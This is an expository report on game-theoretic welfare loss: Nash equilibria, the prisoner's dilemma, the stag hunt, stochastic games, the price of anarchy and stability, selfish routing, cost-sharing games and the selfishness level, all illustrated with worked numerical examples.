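# Nash equilibria with poor social welfare: stochastic games, the price of anarchy and deployed AI agents

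## Games, Nash equilibrium, social welfare and stochastic games

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. Because such an outcome is stable, it is the usual prediction of where self-interested behaviour will settle, whether the participants are firms, drivers, states or computer programs that act for different owners. There may still be another outcome that all of them would prefer, even though each is doing the best it can given what the others do.

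How large the loss can be depends on the game. Some of the theory concerns games that people play once. The rest concerns stochastic games, in which today's choices also change the situation everyone faces tomorrow. For example, boats that take too many fish this year find fewer next year. Both parts of the theory use the same few definitions.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of a set of agents (or "players"), the actions open to each of them, and a rule that gives every agent a number, its payoff, for each combination of actions. Payoffs stand for whatever the agent is after, which may be money, years out of prison or somebody else's happiness. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents, Row and Column, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

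| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each when both could have had 2. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the game around 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded the game as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of a game.

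Agents may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and an agent then compares expected payoffs. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting. Row therefore expects one point more from defecting, whatever q is. Randomising does not help, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium unless agents may randomise. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) showed that, with randomising allowed, an equilibrium always exists when the numbers of agents and actions are finite. The proof takes any combination of strategies and collects all the combinations that "counter" it, meaning that each agent's strategy is a best reply to what the others do in the original. This collection is convex because a blend of two best replies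 is also a best reply. Countering is also preserved in the limit, because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination that counters itself, which is an equilibrium. Nash closed with a remark that matters for welfare. In a two-person zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but "this need not occur in general."

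### What adding up payoffs assumes

Mutual defection is a bad outcome in two precise senses. The first is that it allows a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Switching to mutual cooperation raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 2. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that allows a Pareto improvement, because switching from any of the others makes at least one agent worse off.

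Social welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do, so mutual cooperation is the social optimum and the equilibrium, mutual defection, yields half as much welfare. The sum can rank any two outcomes, including those where one agent gains and another loses, which Pareto comparisons cannot rank. Using the sum assumes that a point for Row is worth the same as a point for Column.

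Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by ten changes only their unit, but it also changes the social optimum. Row still ranks the outcomes in the same order, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is still better for both agents than mutual defection. But the payoffs now sum to 22 for mutual cooperation and 30 when Row defects while Column cooperates and gets nothing, so the social optimum is now the outcome in which Row exploits Column. The dilemma itself requires no comparison of payoffs between agents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but any statement about total welfare does. Money often serves as the common unit, which means treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. A sum also does not reflect distribution, so payoffs of 4 and 0 count the same as 2 and 2.

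Even with a common unit, mutual cooperation may not have the highest total payoff. If a lone defector got 5 here instead of 3, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the players would do better by tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom (2.5 each on average) than by both cooperating (2 each). The standard condition for ruling this out requires the reward for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since the reward is 2 and the average is 1.5.

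Measuring social welfare also requires choosing whose payoffs to add up. Two firms that "cooperate" by keeping prices high benefit each other but harm their customers. In the small games of this section, the sum covers only the two players because nobody else is affected.

### Conflict and miscoordination

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and its welfare is poor. Players can also end up with poor welfare in a game that has a good equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3, and either hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0.

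| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter's best reply is to hunt whatever the other hunts, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, with social welfare of 8 and 6. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and expects 3, the same as from hare. Neither hunter gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag is risky. It is a best reply only for a hunter who is at least 75% sure that the other will hunt stag too. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and is certain of 3 from hare.

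This report's later arguments about remedies all turn on the difference, and it is easy to see why from the two tables.

An announcement that both hunters should hunt stag is enough to make them do so, provided each believes the other heard it, because neither then gains by doing anything else. The same announcement does not work in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent who believes the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Resolving that kind of conflict requires changing the payoffs or the rules, while resolving miscoordination may require changing only what the agents expect. The price of anarchy, the standard measure of lost welfare, is calculated from the worst equilibrium, so it does not distinguish conflict from miscoordination.

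Expectations can be hard to change, though. Skyrms studied populations in which people gradually adopt whatever strategy pays best. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare pays best, so the population stays there. Small random errors eventually move it away from hare, but they move a population away from stag more easily, so in the long run it spends almost all its time hunting hare. However, if agents can also learn whom to hunt with, and they change partners quickly and strategies slowly, the stag hunters find one another and do well, and others imitate them. These are models, and Skyrms cited experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk. Still, the models give no reason to suppose that agents move towards the better equilibrium just because it exists. Mailath (1998) contrasted the equilibria of games, which often differ dramatically, with those of competitive economies, which almost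 always share properties such as efficiency.

### From one decision-maker to many

The games so far end after one move. A Markov decision process models a single agent whose actions also affect the future. In state s, the agent chooses an action a, receives a payoff r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent values the expected total of its payoffs, with a payoff t stages ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor can represent impatience or the probability that there is a next stage, and the expected total is the same either way.

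Let V(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can secure from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The best total from here is the best available mix of payoff now and prospects later.

A stochastic game has the same ingredients and more than one agent. All of them choose at once, and both the payoffs and the odds of the next state depend on the joint action. With one agent the model is the decision process just described; with one state it is a repeated game, the same game over and over, as Berg, in *Stochastic Games*, points out. For agent i the value equation becomes

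Vᵢ(s) = max over xᵢ of E{ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) }.

Here a is the joint action, xᵢ is the agent's own mix of actions in state s, and E averages over everyone's randomising, with the other agents' strategies held fixed. The strategies form an equilibrium if, in every state, each agent's mix attains its maximum. Each agent maximises over only its own part of the joint action, and the other parts come from the other agents' equations, which have the same form. Because these equations depend on each other, a stochastic game, unlike a decision process, can have several sets of values that solve them.

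The equation assumes that agents use Markov (or "stationary") strategies, which depend only on the current state. A history-dependent strategy can also depend on what agents did earlier, for example by cooperating until somebody defects and defecting from then on. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a Markov strategy cannot respond to earlier play, and the only equilibrium in Markov strategies is to defect at every stage. Agents with memory can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the two did not simply defect throughout. Nash replied in written comments that this was weak evidence about a single play. He also described the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

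What counts as memory depends on what the modeller puts into the state. If the state records last round's actions, a strategy that retaliates for them is a Markov strategy.

### A game with two states

The states are Rich and Poor. In Rich, the agents play the prisoner's dilemma from the first table. If both cooperate, they stay in Rich, and if either defects, they move to Poor for the next stage. In Poor, the agents have no choice to make. Both get 0, and they return to Rich with probability 1/2. Let γ be 0.8.

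Each agent's value in Poor is V(Poor) = 0.8 × (½V(Rich) + ½V(Poor)), so V(Poor) = ⅔V(Rich) whatever the agents do in Rich.

If both agents always cooperate, V(Rich) = 2 + 0.8V(Rich), so Rich is worth 10 to each agent and Poor about 6.67. An agent that defects once in Rich gets 3 now and moves the game to Poor, for a total of 3 + 0.8 × 6.67 = 8.33, which is less than 10. In a discounted game of this kind, if changing a strategy at a single stage can't improve it, a longer deviation can't either, so cooperation is an equilibrium. It requires no memory of past play and no punishment by the other agent, because the move to Poor is enough to deter defection.

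Now suppose both always defect. Then V(Rich) = 1 + 0.8 × ⅔V(Rich), which gives 15/7, or about 2.14, and Poor is worth about 1.43. An agent who cooperates once, alone, gets 0 + 0.8 × 1.43 = 1.14. Defection is an equilibrium too. (So is a mixture in which each cooperates in Rich with probability of about 0.72, worth about 5.2 to each.)

The totals for Row from one stage in Rich, including what comes after, depend on which future the agents expect:

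| This stage | Both cooperate from then on | Both defect from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10.00 | 3.71 |
| Row alone defects | 8.33 | 4.14 |
| Both defect | 6.33 | 2.14 |
| Row alone cooperates | 5.33 | 1.14 |

In the middle column, each agent's best reply is to match the other's action, as in a stag hunt. In the right-hand column, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs and odds are the same in both columns, but agents who expect the resource to be wrecked anyway have no reason to spare it.

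When play starts in Rich, social welfare is 20 in the good equilibrium, which is also the social optimum, and about 4.3 in the bad one. Defectors get roughly a fifth of the optimal welfare, compared with half in the one-shot game. The second state creates a good equilibrium that the one-shot game lacks, but it also makes the bad one much worse. The good equilibrium exists only if the agents are patient enough. For γ below 0.4, the extra point from defecting outweighs the future loss, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The agents' actions must also affect the odds of landing in Poor. Otherwise, Markov agents would face a separate one-shot dilemma each time they were in Rich, and they would defect.

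### What Shapley, Fink and Takahashi proved

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley studied games between two players with exactly opposed payoffs, finitely many states and actions, and a positive chance of play ending at every stage. Each such game has a value, which is the expected total payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

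*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) restates the proof in modern notation. The proof also gives a method for calculating the value of each state, which starts with a guess for each one. In each round, the method adds the expected guess for wherever play goes next to every entry in a state's payoff table, solves the resulting one-shot game, and takes that game's value as the new guess for the state. If s is the smallest chance of stopping, each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most 1 − s. All starting guesses therefore converge on the same answer, and the value equation has exactly one solution. A player who uses the optimal mix for each state's one-shot game, built from these values, plays the whole game optimally.

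In a zero-sum game, however, the two players' payoffs always sum to zero, so no equilibrium can be worse for the pair than another. Equilibria can differ in total welfare only when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, and in those games the uniqueness found in the zero-sum case is no longer guaranteed.

Two papers from 1964 dealt with the general case. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had in mind firms that compete over many periods, each weighing its current profits against its position in the next period. He allowed any finite number of players, each with its own discount factor, and proved that an equilibrium in Markov strategies exists. His proof combines Shapley's argument with Nash's. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, an agent faces a one-agent problem, which has a single value for each state by Shapley's shrinking argument. The best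 replies that attain those values form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem again implies that some combination of strategies is a best reply to itself. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, used a closely related proof to reach the same conclusion for games with a positive chance of stopping. He allowed infinitely many actions, such as prices or quantities, as long as the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously.

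The equilibria that Fink and Takahashi found are still equilibria when agents can use memory. If every other agent looks only at the current state, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, in which it gains nothing by remembering the past. Memory can add other equilibria to a stochastic game.

Both theorems use fixed-point arguments to prove that at least one equilibrium exists, but they don't rank the equilibria by welfare or set a lower bound on welfare in the worst one. In the game of Rich and Poor with γ = 0.8, one equilibrium is worth 10 to each agent and another is worth 2.14, and either is enough to satisfy Fink's theorem. With γ = 0.3, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect, which gives each about 1.06, while cooperation would give each 2.86.

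## How much welfare an equilibrium can lose

Most equilibria lose some welfare. When agents can adjust their actions by small amounts, each one stops where its own payoff stops rising, and at that point a small concession by everybody would usually leave everybody better off. The loss ranges from a few per cent of welfare to nearly all of it. The usual measure, the price of anarchy, works well for travel times and money spent, but less well for payoffs whose zero point is arbitrary.

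### Why some loss is normal

Ann and Ben share an office. Ann controls the thermostat, Ben controls the blinds, and both controls run from 0 to 1. Ann would like the thermostat at 0.2 and the blinds at 0.8. Ben would like 0.6 and 0.4. If x is the thermostat setting and y the setting of the blinds, their payoffs are

Ann: −(x − 0.2)² − (y − 0.8)²
Ben: −(x − 0.6)² − (y − 0.4)².

Ann sets the thermostat to 0.2 whatever Ben does, and Ben sets the blinds to 0.4 whatever Ann does. Each gets a payoff of −0.16, all of it due to the device the other person sets.

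Now suppose each moves their own control by a small amount ε towards what the other wants. Ann's move lowers her own payoff by only ε², because she starts at the peak, where her payoff is flat. Ben's move raises her payoff by 0.8ε − ε², because her payoff still slopes in that direction. Her net gain is 0.8ε − 2ε², and Ben's is the same. For ε = 0.01, each gains 0.0078. The best choice is ε = 0.2, which puts the controls at 0.4 and 0.6 and halves each person's discomfort, bringing each payoff to −0.08. Neither would do this alone, since a lone concession lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by ε². The benefit to the other person is an externality, an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own payoff doesn't include.

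The example comes from Dubey's 1983 working paper *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, which uses letters instead of numbers and preceded the 1986 journal article. Dubey credits the example to J. Rogawski and uses it to illustrate a general theorem about games whose payoffs vary smoothly with the agents' choices. In almost all such games, an equilibrium can be efficient (meaning that it allows no Pareto improvement) only if at least one agent is at a corner of its range of choices. "Almost all" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any exception into a game where the rule holds, and that the rule still holds after any small enough change to such a game.

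The proof counts equations. Write down how steeply each agent's payoff rises or falls with each control, with one row per agent and one column per control. In the office, at the equilibrium, this gives

| | Thermostat | Blinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Ben's payoff** | 0.8 | 0 |

At an equilibrium away from the corners, every agent's slope in its own control is zero. Efficiency requires the rows to be linearly dependent, because if they are independent, some combination of small moves raises all the payoffs at once. In a two-by-two table with zeros on the diagonal, the rows are dependent only if one of the other two entries is also zero, which means that Ann doesn't care about a small change in the blinds or Ben doesn't care about a small change in the thermostat. The same argument applies with more agents and controls. The equilibrium conditions give as many equations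 as there are unknowns, and efficiency adds one more. A system with more equations than unknowns has a solution only by coincidence, and a slight change in the payoffs removes it.

The argument does not apply at corners, because an agent there may want to go beyond a limit, in which case even a small move back from it would noticeably lower the agent's payoff. If Ann and Ben both wanted more heat than the thermostat can deliver, Ann would leave it at the maximum and Ben would set the blinds to his taste. That outcome is efficient and remains so when their tastes shift a little.

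In games with finitely many actions, the corners are the pure strategies, in which an agent does not randomise, so in almost every finite game an equilibrium in which everybody randomises is inefficient. The stag hunt has such an equilibrium, in which each hunter expects 3 when both could have had 4. Zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors are exceptions because every outcome has the same total payoff, but a small change to a single payoff stops the game from being zero-sum. Pure equilibria can be efficient, as when both hunters hunt stag, or inefficient, as with mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

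Cohen (1998), in *Cooperation and self-interest*, studied games in which every payoff is an independent random draw. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and one of the four cells is a pure equilibrium. Only the diagonally opposite cell can be a Pareto improvement, because moving to either neighbouring cell would make the agent who changed action worse off. Each agent's equilibrium payoff is the higher of two draws, and a third draw exceeds both with probability 1/3. Both agents therefore prefer the opposite cell to the equilibrium with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

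When two agents have more actions, a pure equilibrium is more likely to be inefficient, because there are more cells that might suit both agents better. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010), a set of slides on Cohen's results, gives a formula for the share of pure equilibria that are inefficient when two agents have the same number of actions. The share is 11% for two actions, 20% for three and 25% for four, and it approaches about 40% as the number of actions grows. For any fixed number of agents, it stays below 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Adding agents eventually lowers the share, because a Pareto improvement has to suit every agent at once. If all agents have the same number of actions, the chance that a pure equilibrium allows a Pareto improvement falls to zero as the number of agents grows without limit.

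An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement can still fall well short of the social optimum. Suppose many agents have two actions each and payoffs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In a pure equilibrium, each agent gets the higher of two draws, which averages about 0.67, while the best possible outcome averages just over 0.8. This gap persists as more agents join because, according to *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020), the average payoffs at the optimum and at the best and worst pure equilibria converge to fixed values. Cohen simulated two-agent games and compared total payoffs. As the number of actions increased, equilibria reached the highest total less and less often. The potential gain from cooperation shrank when measured against the best equilibrium but grew dramatically when measured against the worst.

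These percentages show that an inefficient equilibrium does not require a specially constructed game like the prisoner's dilemma. They are not forecasts for real games, which are not drawn at random.

### The worst equilibrium and the best

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the social optimum. For payoffs, it is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, so it is at most 1. For costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so it is at least 1. (Many authors invert the payoff ratio so that both versions are at least 1.) The price of stability, a name that goes back to work by Anshelevich and colleagues in 2004, is the same comparison for the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1/2. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy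 is 6/8 and the price of stability is 1.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, proposed the worst-case ratio for analysing the internet, where users and providers act for themselves and no authority steers them towards the lowest total delay. Earlier research had mostly compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which presupposes that something guides the agents to it. Computer scientists already had ratios for the loss from not knowing the future and from limited computing power, and this one measured the loss from not coordinating. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first called it the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001.

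In a simple case of their model, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. If they use different links, each has a delay of 1. If each tosses a coin to choose a link, they share a link half the time, so each has an expected delay of 1.5. Coin-tossing is an equilibrium because neither agent can reduce its expected delay by choosing differently while the other tosses a coin. The ratio is 3/2, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that it is never higher on two identical links, however many agents there are and however much traffic each sends.

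Their social cost is the expected load on the busiest link rather than the sum of the delays, though both give the same ratio in the example. The two measures can differ greatly with m agents on m links. Suppose each agent picks a link at random. Each then expects a delay of 2 − 1/m, so the sum of the delays is less than twice the optimum. But the expected load on the busiest link grows without limit as m increases (roughly as log m divided by log log m), while the optimum stays at 1. Operators would therefore draw opposite conclusions about this equilibrium depending on whether they care about average delay or the worst bottleneck.

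### Two roads and an added one

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described what is now the best-known example of a loss from selfish routing. Many drivers choose between two roads from one town to another. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so drivers keep switching until they are all on the narrow road and the trip takes each of them 60 minutes.

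The average travel time is 60(1 − x) + 60x × x, or 60(1 − x + x²), which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and the other half take 30, for an average of 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody is slower, but drivers on the wide road won't stay there when the narrow road takes half as long. With N drivers in all, one more car on the narrow road delays each of the xN cars already there by 60/N minutes, a total of 60x minutes. At x = 1/2, this is 30 minutes of delay to others that the driver does not take into account. A toll equivalent to 30 minutes of the driver's time would correct this.

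Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose there are two routes, each with a narrow stretch that takes 60x minutes when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch that always takes 60 minutes. One route has the narrow stretch first and the other has it last. The drivers split evenly and each takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. Then the authorities open a shortcut that takes no time and links the end of the first narrow stretch to the start of the second, so a driver can use both narrow stretches and no wide one.

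| Share of drivers on the shortcut | Time by the shortcut | Time by either old route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 |
| Half | 90 | 105 |
| All | 120 | 120 |

The first driver to take the shortcut saves half an hour. The shortcut remains faster than the old routes until everyone uses it, and by then the trip takes 120 minutes. Going back to an old route would also take 120 minutes, because every car is on both narrow stretches. If a share f of drivers uses the shortcut, the average time is 90 + 30f² minutes, so the optimum is still 90 minutes, with nobody on the shortcut. The price of anarchy was 1 before the road opened and is 120/90, again 4/3, afterwards.

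Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How bad is selfish routing?* (2000) that 4/3, the ratio in both examples, is the worst case for any road network that meets two conditions. There must be many drivers, each too small to affect the traffic alone, and the delay on every road must be linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic. Pigou's two roads are therefore enough to produce the worst case. All the equilibria of a network that meets these conditions have the same total travel time, so the price of stability is also 4/3 in both examples. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the loss comes from conflict and not miscoordination, so telling drivers about the better arrangement would not bring it about.

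Linearity does a lot of work in this theorem. Suppose the narrow road takes 60xᵖ minutes, so that a higher p means a road that flows freely until it is nearly full and then jams. Everyone still ends up on it and takes 60 minutes, but now the optimum needs to divert only a few drivers to spare the rest most of the delay:

| Power p | Best share on the narrow road | Lowest average time (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
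|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 27.9 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 17.1 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 3.3 | 18.3 |

As p rises, the ratio grows without limit, so no single bound covers all delay functions. But Roughgarden and Tardos proved that whenever delays are continuous and never fall as traffic increases, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total for twice as many drivers on the same roads. A planner who can't control the drivers can therefore compensate by adding capacity.

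### When each agent is large enough to matter

With a finite number of drivers and linear delays, the bound rises from 4/3 to 5/2. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein showed this in 2005, as did Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently. Three drivers are enough to reach the bound.

Each firm owns a main server and a backup server. The delay on a server, in minutes, equals the number of firms using it, and a firm's total delay is the sum over the servers it uses. A firm can run its job on its own two servers or on three of the other firms' servers. Those three are the other two main servers and the backup of the next firm in line (the first firm uses the second's, the second uses the third's and the third uses the first's). If every firm uses its own servers, each has a total delay of 1 + 1 = 2 minutes.

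If all three firms use the others' servers, each main server handles two firms and each backup handles one, so every firm has a delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If one firm switched to its own servers, its main server would go from two firms to three and its backup from one to two, so its delay would still be 3 + 2 = 5. No firm gains by switching, so this arrangement is an equilibrium, with a total delay of 15 instead of 6.

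The firm stays where it is because it is large enough to slow down any server it moves to. A single driver among thousands making the same move would face delays of 2 and 1 on the home servers, 3 in all, and would switch at once. Large agents are therefore less willing to leave a bad arrangement. The loss here is also easier to repair than the loss in Pigou's example. All three firms staying on their own servers is also an equilibrium (a firm that left would have a delay of 6), so the price of stability of this game is 1 and an agreement among the firms to stay would hold without enforcement.

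### Sharing the cost of a facility

In the traffic examples, agents harm one another by sharing a resource. Sharing can also help agents by letting them split a cost, and then the best and worst equilibria can differ greatly in welfare. In a fair cost-sharing game, each agent chooses among facilities, and the users of each facility divide its fixed cost equally.

Let n agents choose between a facility that costs 1 and a facility that costs n, with each facility's cost split equally among its users. If everyone uses the expensive one, each agent pays 1. An agent who switched to the cheap one would be its only user and would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. The agents pay n in total, but would pay only 1 in total if they all used the cheap one. No cost-sharing game with n agents has a higher ratio than n between these totals, because an agent in equilibrium never pays more than the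 full cost of the facilities it uses in the optimum, which is at most the optimum's total cost.

But if everyone starts at the cheap facility, each pays 1/n and nobody wants to leave. The game's price of stability is 1, while its price of anarchy is n.

Other cost-sharing games have no good equilibrium. Suppose a shared facility costs slightly more than 1, say 1.01, and each agent also has a private alternative. The first agent's costs 1, the second's 1/2, the third's 1/3, and so on down to 1/n. The cheapest arrangement is for all of them to share, at 1.01/n each. But the last agent's private facility costs only 1/n, so it leaves. The remaining agents now pay 1.01/(n − 1) each, which is more than the next agent's alternative costs, so that agent leaves too. This continues until every agent uses its own facility and the total cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum, written Hₙ, grows about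 as fast as the logarithm of n. It is 2.9 for ten agents and 7.5 for a thousand.

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium of a cost-sharing game costs at most Hₙ times the optimum. Their proof gives every outcome a score, to which a facility with cost c and k users adds c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). An agent that joins as the k-th user pays c/k and raises the score by c/k, so when an agent switches, the score changes by the same amount as the agent's bill. The outcome with the lowest score is an equilibrium, because any switch that reduced an agent's bill would lower the score further. An outcome's score is at least its cost and at most Hₙ times its cost. The equilibrium with the lowest score therefore costs no more than its score, which is at most the score of the optimum, which is at most Hₙ times the optimal cost.

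For a thousand agents, the worst case is thus a factor of 1,000 if they can reach any equilibrium, and about 7.5 if something steers them to the best one. The smaller figure is relevant only if someone can steer the agents, for instance by setting the defaults they start from.

### What happens when the zero point moves

If we add 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent still gains exactly one point by defecting, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But welfare is now 22 at the equilibrium and 24 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy rises from 1/2 to 0.92, and a severe problem now seems minor.

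| Added to every payoff | Welfare, both defect | Welfare, both cooperate | Fraction kept | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 22 | 24 | 0.92 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the last row, the ratio no longer makes sense. The welfare gap is the same in every row, but it depends on the unit and would be 200 if the payoffs were in cents instead of dollars. In stochastic games, the distortion builds up over time. In the game of Rich and Poor with a discount factor of 0.8, adding 10 points per stage, whatever the state or the actions, raises every value by 50. The bad equilibrium then keeps 87% of the optimal welfare, up from about 21%.

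This problem affects costs less, because a travel time of zero and a bill of zero are real quantities. But if all the drivers in Pigou's example first had to spend an hour on the same motorway, the ratio would drop from 60/45, or 1.33, to 120/105, or 1.14, although their choice between the two roads would be the same.

### How much an agent would have to care

Apt and Schäfer's *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* uses a different measure. It adds α times the social welfare to each agent's original payoff, so that agents care to some extent about the total. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some social optimum is a pure equilibrium.

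For the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator now gets 2 + 4α, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 + 3α. Cooperation is a best reply if 2 + 4α ≥ 3 + 3α, which gives α ≥ 1, so the selfishness level is 1. An agent with α = 1 counts its own payoff twice (once directly and once in the total) and the other agent's once, so each has to care half as much about the other as about itself. Adding 10 to every payoff changes the condition to 12 + 24α ≥ 13 + 23α, which again gives α ≥ 1. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the selfishness level either.

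Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of a deviation from the social optimum as the agent's gain divided by the group's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the defector gains 1 and total welfare falls from 4 to 3, so the appeal factor is 1. They prove that the largest appeal factor among the profitable deviations determines the selfishness level, which makes the calculation shorter.

A designer could achieve the same effect by redistributing payoffs instead of changing what agents care about. With two agents and α = 1, each would keep a third of its own payoff and receive a third of the total. Mutual cooperation would still pay 2 each, a lone defector would get 2 instead of 3, and the designer would not have to put in any money. Mutual defection would pay 1 each and a lone cooperator would also get 1, so at exactly this level mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria. The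 selfishness level, like the price of stability, concerns only the best equilibrium. The stag hunt, for example, has a selfishness level of 0 even though it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to chase hares.

The selfishness level measures how hard the optimum is to sustain, not how much welfare the agents lose without it. If mutual defection gave each agent 0.01 instead of 1, the equilibrium would keep 1/200 of the optimal welfare, but the selfishness level would still be 1 because its calculation does not use the payoffs for mutual defection. Apt and Schäfer prove more generally that for any positive selfishness level and any degree of welfare loss in the best equilibrium, some finite game has both.

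In a public goods game, the selfishness level can change with the size of the group even when the price of anarchy stays the same. Each of n agents decides how much of its money to put into a common pot, and all n then receive equal shares of c times the total. With c = 2, nobody contributes in equilibrium, and the group ends up with half of what it could have had, whether it has four members or a hundred. A member who holds back one unit gains 1 − c/n, while the group loses c − 1. The selfishness level is the ratio of that gain to that loss, which is 0.5 for four members and 0.98 for a hundred. Apt and Schäfer point out that people in experiments also free-ride more in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

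The selfishness level is infinite for some standard games, including the tragedy of the commons and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. The calculus behind Dubey's theorem suggests why, and the office example shows it most simply. If Ann turns the thermostat by ε from the best settings, 0.4 and 0.6, towards her own preference, she gains about 0.4ε and the two of them together lose 2ε². The appeal factor is therefore about 0.2/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

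Apt and Schäfer conclude that when the selfishness level is infinite, agents cannot reach cooperation by caring about the total payoff. This is true of the exact optimum, but moderate concern for the total may still bring agents close to it. With α = 1, Ann would set the thermostat to 0.33 and Ben would set the blinds to 0.53. Each would have a payoff of −0.089, compared with −0.16 in the original equilibrium and −0.08 at the optimum, so they would close about 89% of the gap.

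### Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, keep the ratio but change the definition of welfare. They start from the standard theory of choice under risk, which fixes each agent's payoffs only up to a unit and a zero point, both of which can differ between agents. Changing one agent's unit doesn't change the equilibria but can move the social optimum, as multiplying Row's payoffs by ten did. Changing a unit or a zero point can also change the price of anarchy.

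Their definition first replaces each agent's payoff with its surplus over a baseline outcome, such as the one in which the agent receives nothing. Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs, including the one at the baseline, then leaves its surplus unchanged. The definition then multiplies the surpluses instead of adding them. Changing the unit of one agent's payoffs scales the products at the equilibrium and at the optimum by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

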